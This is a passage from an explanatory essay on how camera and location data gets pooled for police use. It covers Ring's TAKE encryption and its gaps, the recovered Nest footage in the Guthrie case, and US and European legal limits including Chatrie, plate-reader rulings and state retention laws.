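The camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes. The software derives a 24-hour key from a root key, one-hour keys from the 24-hour key, and five-minute keys from the one-hour keys. Each member of the group can derive these keys separately, so the camera doesn't have to send out each new one.

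Ring keeps its root keys in a *secure enclave*, an isolated computing environment that has no permanent storage and that Ring's staff cannot log in to. When a feature such as Video Search needs a clip, the enclave releases the five-minute keys for that clip to the feature's software. Once a key is 24 hours old, the enclave overwrites the secret behind it with a new value from which nobody can feasibly work out the old one. The database has no backups, so at any moment Ring has access to about 288 five-minute keys for each camera, covering the past day.

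The owner's devices store their keys permanently. If the owner plays an old clip or asks Ring to process one, the Ring app sends Ring the keys, and Ring discards them when it has finished. The app picks a key from whichever layer covers the period, so a request for a whole hour of video could involve sending the one-hour key. Ring's servers can't force the app to send a key.

End-to-end encryption uses the same system without the cloud member. The owner can turn it on for some cameras and leave others on TAKE. This is who can decrypt a clip in each case:

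| | Old default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 24 hours | Ring and the owner | Ring, for features active on the account, and the owner | The owner |
| After 24 hours | Ring and the owner | The owner, and Ring when the app lends it a key | The owner |
| Other people the owner has given access | Yes | Yes, for clips recorded after they joined | Not available |
| After 24 hours, if the owner has lost every device and recovery method | Ring | Only people the owner had given access | Nobody |

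An owner who turns on end-to-end encryption loses many features. Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)* lists more than 20 that the older version of its encryption disabled, including person detection, round-the-clock recording, Familiar Faces and watching the camera on an Amazon screen. Ring has since replaced it with a version that allows round-the-clock recording but still rules out Video Search, written descriptions of clips and any alert that relies on Ring's servers. The new version also removes other people's access, so a couple with separate Ring accounts couldn't both watch the camera at their front door.

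TAKE requires owners to give up much less, which is why Ring can make it the default. When Ring announced it, the company planned to introduce it in phases from September 2026 and make it standard worldwide "once fully rolled out", but gave no completion date. Customers receive a notice when they can enrol. Enrolling does not change the protection on existing clips, so Ring can still access them until the owner deletes them or they expire. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* mentions a delay of up to 72 hours after a deletion request.

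Many older cameras can't encrypt video themselves. Ring encrypts their video when it reaches the company's servers, so Ring first receives it in readable form. These cameras can use TAKE but not end-to-end encryption.

### What TAKE leaves open

TechSpot expected TAKE to limit what Ring can share with police. That seems right for older clips. If a warrant arrives on the third day, Ring should have the encrypted video but no key. If police had asked Ring to preserve the account's data, Ring could keep the encrypted file, but according to the white paper it would delete the key on schedule.

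It is less clear whether Ring would decrypt a clip for a warrant that arrived within the first 24 hours. The enclave is supposed to release keys only for features on the owner's account, which don't include answering a warrant. The white paper mentions that Ring has updated its law enforcement guidelines for TAKE, but it doesn't explain whether this would happen. In the EFF article *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) accept that the design might add a "speed bump" but argue that people should demand far more privacy from a doorbell.

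The walk past 40 houses shows how much depends on timing. Suppose Ring gave police a tool to search all 40 cameras, which it doesn't, and that one owner in 20 would send in clips if police asked. All 40 cameras use the same form of encryption. The chance of finding at least one recording of the woman would be:

| When police search | Old default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same evening | 98.5% | 98.5% | 18% |
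| Three days later | 98.5% | 18% | 18% |
| Continuously, from before the walk | 98.5% | 98.5% | 18% |

A continuous search would check each new clip within a few minutes, while Ring still had the key, and save any match, so a 24-hour limit would make no difference. TAKE would still protect well against a detective who becomes interested in someone next week.

Search Party is the closest thing Ring has to such a search, and the white paper never mentions it. Ring promises that TAKE keeps the company's full set of features, so Search Party probably works with it, at least on clips from the past day. It may need help from the owner's app to check anything older. It can't run on Ring's servers with end-to-end encryption. (The help page for the older version doesn't include Search Party in its list of disabled features, but the list may simply be incomplete.)

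Deleting a key also doesn't delete the information that software has already extracted from the video. Ring can write a description of a clip, such as "a person in a red jacket walks past". The white paper sets a time limit for the keys but not for descriptions or other results. If Ring keeps the descriptions longer than the keys, someone could search them after the video has become unreadable, and the text might be enough to answer a fleet query.

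Neither form of encryption hides timestamps and technical headers, because Ring's servers need them to store and send the video. On a street where cameras record only when something moves, twelve clips that start a few seconds apart suggest that somebody walked past all twelve houses. The timestamps would not reveal who it was, but if police already had one clear picture of the person from a shop, they could use the times to work out which way the person went.

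The enclave protects keys better than video, because once it releases a key, Ring's ordinary servers decrypt and analyse the clip. Ring says those servers keep the key only in memory and erase it afterwards. Ring is exploring a stricter design that would also run the analysis inside an enclave.

Owners also have to trust Ring's updates. Only the owner's app can add the cloud member to a camera's group, so Ring's servers can't add it themselves. But Ring also writes the app, so an update could add the cloud member back, or lend keys for some new purpose after the owner taps "agree" on a screen they haven't read. A tamper-evident log records when end-to-end encryption is turned on or off, so a careful owner could notice the first of these changes.

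Encryption does not protect clips that owners choose to share with the police. In *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns*, Engadget pointed out that Familiar Faces was still available, and saw little change in Ring's general attitude to surveillance.

### A Nest video that should have been gone

A case in Arizona in early 2026 shows why it matters how a company deletes things. Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie, went missing from her home on 1 February. Someone had removed the Google Nest camera at her front door. Fortune (2026) reported that it disconnected just before 2 a.m. and that its software detected movement minutes later. (WBHM's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* puts the gap at about half an hour.)

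The county sheriff, Chris Nanos, told reporters there was no video, because Guthrie had no paid subscription and the system had overwritten the data. On 10 February, the FBI released footage of a masked, armed person at her door. Its director, Kash Patel, said investigators had recovered the footage from "residual data located in backend systems". Fortune (2026) credited Google with the recovery.

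The video should have disappeared within three to six hours under Nest's free plan, according to CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*. Security expert Alex Stamos told CBS that systems like this often just mark a file for deletion. The customer can no longer see it, but the data may stay on the disk until the company needs the space. Patrick Jackson, of the privacy company Disconnect, suggested that Google might keep video for longer when a camera detects tampering. Google gave no details. Stamos's explanation is more likely because it requires no secret feature, but neither man had inside knowledge of the case.

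Most people would be glad that Google found the video. But Guthrie could not watch it on her plan after a few hours, and her visitors would have had even less reason to think it still existed. If leftover data can survive for more than a week, police may still be able to obtain video after the short retention period listed on a product page has ended.

Destroying the key deals with this problem. Under TAKE, leftover copies of a clip could sit on a disk for months but be unreadable, because Ring would have overwritten the key, which is much smaller. The same design would have made Guthrie's case harder, because a company that had deleted its keys after 24 hours would have recovered only encrypted files. Investigators would have needed her phone or one of her recovery methods, and she was missing. The backup key that Ring offers to store on the camera wouldn't have helped either, because the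 intruder had apparently taken the camera. A relative with shared access could have opened the clip under TAKE, but end-to-end encryption doesn't allow shared access.

### Ranking the choices

The table ranks five design choices by how much pooling each one prevents, starting with the most effective.

| Choice | What it stops | What can still happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting the data | Every later search of that device | Other devices may record the same person | The owner has no record either, even after a burglary |
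| Keys that only the owner has | Searches and disclosure by the operator | Owners can share clips, and police can serve a warrant on them | Fewer features, and lost keys mean lost video |
| Processing on the device | Searches of a central store | The device may still report a match | Police can't start from a place and find an unknown suspect |
| Short retention | Searches that begin late | Police can search early or continuously | Evidence may be gone before anyone reports the crime |
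| Features that are off by default | Searches of devices whose owners never change the setting | The operator can prompt owners or change the default | Fewer lost dogs, and perhaps fewer missing people, get home |

On-device processing is the hardest change to classify because its effect depends on what the device sends out. Google's redesign worked very well because the phone keeps the history and sends nothing back, and Google can't read the backups. A camera that checked its own video for a face and then alerted the police would do nothing to prevent pooling, even though the processing happened on the device. Buyers can get some of the benefit by choosing a camera with local storage, an option Wroclawski includes in his advice on security cameras, but they would still need to check what the camera sends out.

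Owners lose little when footage is deleted quickly, because they rarely watch last month's clips, but a victim who takes weeks to report an assault may find that the evidence is gone. An operator could reduce this risk by letting owners save particular clips. This would still protect privacy, because a few hundred saved clips are much less useful for following a stranger than everything the cameras recorded.

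Off-by-default features come last mainly because of Location History, which more than 500 million people turned on even though it was off by default. A default like this protects people only as long as the operator is willing to let most owners leave the feature off. In the example of the 40 houses, if repeated prompts persuade a third of owners to turn on police searches, as with Google's users in 2019, the chance of finding the woman rises from 18% to about 74%.

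Operators can also undo some of these choices more easily than others. Changing a default could expose every saved clip overnight. Google could have phones upload their histories again, and Ring could have its app temporarily share old keys, but either company would have to release new software and would probably attract attention. No update can recover a walk that the cameras never recorded or a clip whose last key is gone.

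## Laws, court rulings and contracts that limit pooling

Legal limits can remain in place even if Google or Ring releases new software that reverses its design changes, because neither company can overturn a statute or a Supreme Court ruling. But most of these limits cover only some of the five ways police get data: asking owners, compelling the operator, obtaining emergency disclosures, searching a shared database and buying data.

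### When taking data from a company is a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a *search*. Otherwise, only a statute or the company's own rules can stop them. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had recorded a man's calls from a public phone box. Since that case, the Supreme Court has called it a search when officers intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

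For decades this test gave little protection to records that companies held. The Court ruled in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 that a phone subscriber had none in the numbers he dialled. The Court reasoned that each man had voluntarily given the information to a company and so took the risk that the company would pass it on. Applied literally, this rule, known as the *third-party doctrine*, would leave almost everything in an operator's cloud outside the Fourth Amendment's protection.

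The Court first refused to apply the doctrine to phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies ordered a phone company to supply seven days of records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court called this a search, partly because a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes. Phone companies also keep such records on everyone, so police can pick a person later and trace their past movements. Carpenter could have avoided creating the records only by giving up his phone. The Court didn't decide whether police could get less than a week of records without a warrant.

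That question arose again in *Chatrie v. United States*, the case about the geofence warrant for phones near a credit union. On 29 June 2026, six justices agreed that police had conducted a search when they got Okello Chatrie's Location History from Google, and three dissented. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the main opinion, and four of the other five justices in the majority joined it.

The U.S. Supreme Court found Google's location records more revealing than the cell-site records in *Carpenter v. United States*. Google's records were far more precise, contained about 720 positions a day instead of 101, and could show which floor of a building someone was on. Users also consulted their own histories, for example to remember a restaurant, so Justice Kagan compared the records to a personal journal that happened to be on Google's servers.

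The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to matter. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer may be what someone wants to keep private. She added that the Court had never used the amount of information found to decide whether a search took place. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A time limit would also be hard to apply, because police could request six hours of data and then another six starting half an hour later.

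Kagan's most important answer for fleets was that police could choose any two hours, after the event, from a database that recorded everything. The small size of the extract did little to limit that power, which she called "a virtual panopticon", after a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time.

Chatrie had turned Location History on, and the government argued that he had therefore accepted the risk, since about two-thirds of Google's account holders did not use it. Kagan objected that Google's prompts pressed people to agree without telling them how often Google would record their location, how precisely, or how the government might get the data. She also thought a test based on popularity would be unworkable. The government's lawyer had conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of users had opted in, so people's constitutional rights could depend on an app's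 market share. Sending an email or saving a photo online also requires some kind of opt-in, and Kagan refused to treat ordinary phone use as sharing with the police.

Justice Samuel Alito would have applied the third-party doctrine. In his view, Chatrie had chosen a service that his phone didn't need, and Google used the data for its own business, much as a bank uses its customers' records. Police had asked about two hours around a credit union, which is a public place. Alito also pointed out that card payments can reveal a visit to a clinic or a gift to a political group, yet the Constitution still doesn't require a warrant for bank records. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with him that Chatrie had given up his data voluntarily. (Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have taken the case.)

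The comparison with bank records is the dissent's best point. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, made the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He called the third-party doctrine indefensible and would treat location history as Chatrie's personal property, left in Google's care.

### What Chatrie left open

The Court decided only that a search had taken place, and it sent the case back to a federal appeals court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that it wasn't, because officers could choose whom to get more data on without going back to a judge. They had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. Even then, three of the nine records showed trips to or from sensitive places (homes, a school and a hospital).

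It is unclear whether geofence warrants can ever be valid. Another appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Fourth Amendment forbids them outright. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing. Courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers relied in good faith on a warrant, and that exception is likely to apply here, according to NC Criminal Law. Excluding evidence also does little for people whom police never charge, presumably including most of the other 18 phone users.

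*Chatrie* leaves some of the ways data reaches the police largely unchanged. The Court noted that officers can still act without a warrant in a genuine emergency. The ruling also doesn't restrict owners who choose to send in clips, because the Fourth Amendment limits the government, and a resident who answers one of Ring's Community Requests is a private person giving away their own recording.

The woman in that recording has weak grounds to object. Kagan relied partly on Location History being the user's own record, but the doorbell clip belongs to the doorbell's owner. A defendant can't usually rely on someone else's rights either. Alito used that rule to dismiss the point that police had drawn their circle around a church as well as the credit union.

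If police compiled a week of someone's movements from many owners' clips, that person could argue that the whole record invaded their privacy even though no single clip did. *Chatrie* supports that argument but doesn't settle it. Kagan distinguished *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 case in which the Court found no search when officers used a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads. A phone's location history includes its owner's movements indoors, while doorbells mostly film the street and the front path.

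Purchased data is another large gap because, as EFF points out, data brokers still provide phone location records to police. *Chatrie* involved data that police demanded from a company under a court order, so the government can argue that buying from a willing seller is different. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public-interest firm, suggested in The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* that the ruling could affect purchases too. The prominent rulings since then have concerned plate readers, so his suggestion remains untested.

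### Courts disagree about plate readers

Before *Chatrie*, courts had nearly always let police search plate reader databases without a warrant. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* argues that the opinion doesn't mention plate readers. The company also says that its cameras photograph cars in public view, while Google's records tracked people into private places. Soyfer replies that the justices looked at everything the database held, not just the part police had used. Flock collects data on about 20 billion plates a month.

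Three federal trial judges reached decisions in the autumn of 2026:

| Case | What police obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| California, September | Four photographs from each of two cities' cameras, in a kidnapping investigation | No |
| Oklahoma, October | More than 50 sightings over a month, across several states | Yes |
| Alabama, November | Results of a plate database query, in a case about transporting a minor for sex | No |

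Law professor Orin Kerr wrote in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) that the California ruling, *United States v. Riley*, was the first he knew of on Flock's cameras after *Chatrie*. The judge found that the photographs let police infer some of the defendant's route but did not amount to a detailed log of his movements or reveal his private associations.

The Oklahoma facts were much less favourable to the police. Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, ran a Flock search on a passing car knowing only that it had a California plate. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports that he gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. The results let him trace Melissa Kyle's journey from Missouri through Oklahoma towards the California–Arizona border and back. Judge Sara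 Hill wrote that people might expect a friend to mention seeing their car by a shop last week, but not to produce a 30-day log of everywhere it had been. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence, which included 91 pounds of methamphetamine, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. In his view, each camera provides only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and a court must not speculate about what Flock may be able to do in future (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

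Hill and Lewis disagree about whether to judge a single sighting or the whole pool, and people disagree about doorbell cameras in the same way. Lewis is right that one camera can't follow a car. But Kagan wrote that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, and an officer who queries a plate doesn't know whether the system will return four photographs or fifty. If the need for a warrant depended on the number of photographs, nobody could tell beforehand whether the officer needed one.

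In an earlier ruling, quoted in the legal blog post *N.D.Ohio*, a federal judge in Ohio listed cases involving license plate data that ranged from two images of a car to a single Flock query that returned 2,500 results, the maximum. The judge let the prosecution use the plate data but warned that such evidence was "at risk in the absence of a warrant".

Lewis's position still has the stronger support for public roads, because *Knotts* remains good law. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) takes recent federal and state cases as a sign that plate readers are unconstitutional, but the piece appeared two weeks before news of the Alabama ruling. Hill's ruling binds no other judge, but Lewis will be bound by the decision of the federal appeals court that covers Alabama. That court heard arguments on the same question on 29 July and had not ruled by mid-September.

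A warrant requirement also wouldn't prevent every mistake. After a crash in Florida killed three people in October 2025, investigators used Flock to find a black Dodge Durango nearby. Its owner, Lindsey Isaacs, spent 13 days in jail, although her car didn't have a scratch on it. R Street Institute blames investigators for trusting the system over common sense. A judge might well have approved the search, because police were looking for a particular kind of car after a fatal crash.

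### Retention limits

State legislatures can act without waiting for the Supreme Court. Some have limited how long police may keep license plate records, and these limits work no matter who wants to search the records.

New Hampshire has the strictest well-known rule on keeping license plate records. Police there must destroy each record within three minutes unless it triggers an alert that leads to a result such as an arrest or a citation, or matches a missing or wanted person. Police can still spot a stolen car as it passes a camera, because the software immediately compares its plate with a list of wanted vehicles. But they can't use the deleted records to find out later where someone drove.

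A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 lets police keep license plate reader records for 21 days. It also limits searches to purposes such as criminal investigations and missing people, and restricts sharing outside the state. If Kyle's 50 sightings had been spread evenly over 30 days, a 21-day limit would still have left the deputy with about 35 of them, while a three-minute limit would have left him with almost none.

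Virginia's rule still prevents searches that go back several months, and detectives often need more than three minutes to learn that a crime has happened. But the same law exempts plate data and search logs from public records requests, which have provided much of what is publicly known about Flock's network. The exemption will make it harder for outsiders to check whether Virginia's police obey the law's other limits.

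### Bans that a setting can defeat

Several states have tried to control how license plate data is shared. Since 2024, Illinois has barred police from sharing it to enforce other states' abortion laws or to investigate someone's immigration status. Such rules work best when an outside agency has to request the data, because a local officer can then refuse. In a shared database, an outside officer can search without asking anyone at the local department.

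Washington State's Keep Washington Working Act of 2019 restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, but a camera setting can defeat that restriction. University of Washington researchers found that Border Patrol had searched the cameras of departments that had not explicitly authorised it, possibly because someone had once turned on National Lookup, Flock's nationwide search. Border Patrol ran these searches without asking local officers for help.

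A 2015 California law forbids police to share license-plate data with agencies outside the state. After the ACLU and others wrote to more than 70 police departments, the state's attorney general told departments to stop sharing it. But Flock later told the city of Santa Cruz that the design of its system had let agencies outside California search the city's data, according to *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026).

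Flock then built the ban into the software. It turned off national searches for California agencies, stopped them from setting up one-to-one sharing with departments outside California, and blocked searches that mentioned ICE, Border Patrol or immigration. Blocking the connections is more effective than filtering words, because an officer in another state can't get around it by rewording the search. A word filter doesn't stop someone who enters "investigation", one of the reasons Border Patrol gave in Washington.

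A state can also keep unlawfully gathered data out of court. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) reported that an Oklahoma county judge had refused to accept plate reader evidence, citing state privacy statutes and a 2016 law meant to reduce uninsured driving. Excluding evidence gives police a reason to obey the law, at least when they hope to prosecute, but it does little to deter an officer who is using plate readers to follow a former partner.

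### Local votes and newer state measures

Some cities require a public vote before police acquire surveillance equipment. San Francisco adopted such an ordinance in 2019. Officials must explain a purchase in advance, so residents can object before the vote. But a vote on cameras covers their sharing settings only if the ordinance says so. Cities can also loosen these rules. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors let police watch private cameras live in some circumstances with the owners' permission. In 2024, voters let police start using new surveillance technology before the supervisors had approved a policy for it.

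States took different approaches in 2026, and Florida used its control of state roads. On 31 August, transport officials there ordered local police to remove plate readers from land beside state highways within 30 days, citing privacy concerns, reports of misuse and the technology's rapid spread, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026). Removed cameras can't add to any pool, but the order didn't cover city streets or private car parks, and officials could withdraw it more easily than the legislature could repeal a statute.

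Kentucky's new plate camera law also took effect in the summer. Brown and Canon (2026) argue in *The Supreme Court has a message for Kentucky on surveillance* that the law already looks inconsistent with *Chatrie*. They are predicting how courts will treat plate readers, and given the Alabama ruling, they could be wrong.

A few laws cover ways of getting personal data that the Supreme Court left alone. In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar government agencies from buying certain kinds of personal data, including location records, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The law can't stop federal agencies from buying the same data. The US House of Representatives passed a similar national bill in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

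The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects people even if they are not a company's customers. It requires the company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and lets that person sue if it doesn't. When Ring launched Familiar Faces in December 2025, it did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which all have laws on biometric data or face recognition. Elsewhere, it left owners to obtain any consent the law required. The exclusions are good evidence that a legal duty to bystanders can change a product.

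### Cancelled contracts and Flock's new controls

A city that dislikes how a shared network operates can leave it. Gioino counted at least 30 cities that ended contracts with Flock between the start of 2025 and March 2026. By November, according to Tokson, more than 80 had cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers of any make. That is less than 2% of the number of cities where Flock alone was active, which was more than 5,000.

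Cities pulled back from Flock cameras for different reasons. Santa Cruz voted to leave after learning about the out-of-state searches. The mayor of Flagstaff, Arizona, had hoped to use the cameras but gave in to "community outrage". Windsor, Connecticut, also pulled back, although an official there said the cameras had been valuable in investigations. Cities in Washington State switched cameras off after a judge ruled that the images were public records (UW Center for Human Rights, *Washington cities turn off Flock cameras after public records ruling*, 2025). They may have feared that anyone, including a stalker, could request pictures of a particular car.

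Ring's Super Bowl advertisement added to the pressure, even though it was for a product unrelated to Flock. A Flock spokesperson told Gioino that cities that leave are doing themselves a disservice, because the company can adapt its system to local laws and values. That is a fair argument for negotiating first, but Santa Cruz was covered by a protective law from the beginning and still had to learn from Flock that the system had violated it.

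Leaving Flock has limited effects on a city's residents. Santa Cruz had only eight cameras, and a resident who drives to the next town may pass cameras whose records police elsewhere can still search. The city could also buy similar equipment from Motorola or Genetec. Flock may also still be able to share data it has already collected, because its standard contract gives it a "perpetual" licence to disclose an agency's data for investigative purposes. Boston police and the Massachusetts branch of the ACLU demanded changes to those terms so that the department could restrict sharing.

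Flock introduced new controls on 13 August 2026. *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026) describes them as an attempt to curb fears about surveillance and police misuse. The company now requires police customers to use a tool that flags unusual searches. The tool could help detect the misuse that outsiders find hardest to spot, such as an officer repeatedly looking up the same private car.

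There is little evidence yet of what the controls have achieved. The police firings in Savannah, Georgia, that same month suggest that audits can work when a department looks at them. The firings don't show that the new controls reduced misuse, and they probably happened too early for the controls to have contributed much. A better test would compare confirmed misuse before and after August in departments that reviewed their logs equally carefully in both periods. Otherwise, a rise in flagged searches could mean either more misuse or better detection.

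Flock has also made outside checks harder by removing plate numbers, officers' names and written reasons from the audits it sends to other departments. A police chief who reviews the department's own logs will catch some officers misusing the network, but the chief may share an officer's view of what counts as a good reason for a search. Police in Buford, Georgia, for example, used the network to check where pupils lived and considered that a good reason.

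### European rules start with the camera's owner

European law puts duties on the person who sets up a camera. The leading case began in the Czech Republic, where František Ryneš put up a camera after several attacks on his family's house. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In October 2007, someone broke a window, and Ryneš gave police a recording that led them to two suspects. One of the suspects complained, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law by recording people on the footpath without informing them or getting their consent.

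Data protection law doesn't apply to "purely personal or household" activity, and Ryneš argued that this exempted his home camera. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2014 because the camera also covered a public space. The Court did not ban such cameras, and it noted that the law could take account of his legitimate interest in protecting his home and family.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the older rules in May 2018, has a similar household exemption that does not cover a doorbell filming the pavement. The doorbell's owner should therefore have a good reason for filming, limit what it records, inform people and respond to requests for copies or deletion. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. In 2021, an English county court found that a man's Ring cameras had breached his neighbour's data rights, partly because their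 microphones could pick up conversations some distance away.

A passer-by in Europe can therefore make a legal claim against an owner, which the woman on the pavement cannot do under *Chatrie*. Such claims are still an awkward way to deal with a fleet of devices. The courier who visits a hundred houses would have to contact a hundred owners, most of whom probably don't know about the *Ryneš* ruling.

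The GDPR's rule of *purpose limitation* is more directly relevant to pooling. Someone who collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. A company that stored video so that owners could check their front doors would need to justify using it for a neighbourhood search. But the rule has exceptions for crime. An owner can normally report an offence and hand over the evidence, as Ryneš did, and national laws can give police wider access. Each recipient can also describe its own purpose broadly, so a clip could pass between several recipients without any step looking unlawful.

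Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. Since the same date, the Act has also banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage.

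Police can still run face recognition on recorded video, under looser conditions than for live video. The rules for recordings matter more here than the ban on live use, because a search of saved doorbell clips would usually fall under them. They require authorisation and a link to a particular crime or missing person. However, they are among the "high-risk" rules originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, which the EU has since moved to postpone to 2 December 2027.

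A search for a red jacket or a number plate may avoid the biometric rules, because neither is a measurement of anyone's body. The GDPR and the law on police data would still apply. Someone could learn a lot from that kind of search. The New York dashcam study, for example, found food trucks and delivery workers without using faces.

### Which routes each measure closes

The table ignores how well officials enforce each measure, which can matter as much as its wording.

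| Measure | Police route it affects | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatrie* | Compelling a company to supply phone locations without a warrant | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| Short retention of plate records | Searching a shared database, or demanding its records, after the limit | The state legislature |
| Ban on sharing outside the state | Searches of a shared database by outside agencies | The state legislature, or in practice whoever controls the settings |
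| Required public vote | Setting up a new shared database | The council or the voters |
| Cancelled contract | Searches of that city's cameras | The council, by signing a new contract |
| Flock's filters and audits | Searches of a shared database for forbidden reasons | Flock |
| Montana's limit on purchases | Buying data | The state legislature |
| Illinois's biometric law | None directly, but it leaves less face data for police to obtain | The state legislature |
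| European data protection law | All five, by limiting what owners and companies may collect and reuse | EU lawmakers, or the EU's top court on how to read it |

None of the American measures in the table stops an owner from volunteering a clip, and few people would want a law that did. A state could instead limit what police do with the clips, for example by requiring them to delete irrelevant ones and forbidding them to pass the rest to another agency for a different purpose. In the church hall example, either rule would have kept the clip from the officer who later checked the man's job application.

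The exception for emergency disclosures is hard to close for a similar reason, since someone could die because of a delay. A legislature could require the operator to report each disclosure to a judge afterwards. The judge couldn't undo the disclosure of the video, but would find out if the emergency wasn't genuine.

A gap in one measure can also weaken another. Suppose a state requires a warrant for every plate search but doesn't restrict purchases. A police department could then buy similar records from a private company whose cameras scan cars in shopping centres. If the state bans purchases too but allows unlimited sharing, an officer could ask a colleague in another state to run the search. A three-minute retention limit is less vulnerable to this because deleted records can't be sold or shared. But the limit applies only to cameras the law covers, and New Hampshire's law doesn't cover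 those in Massachusetts, where its drivers regularly travel.
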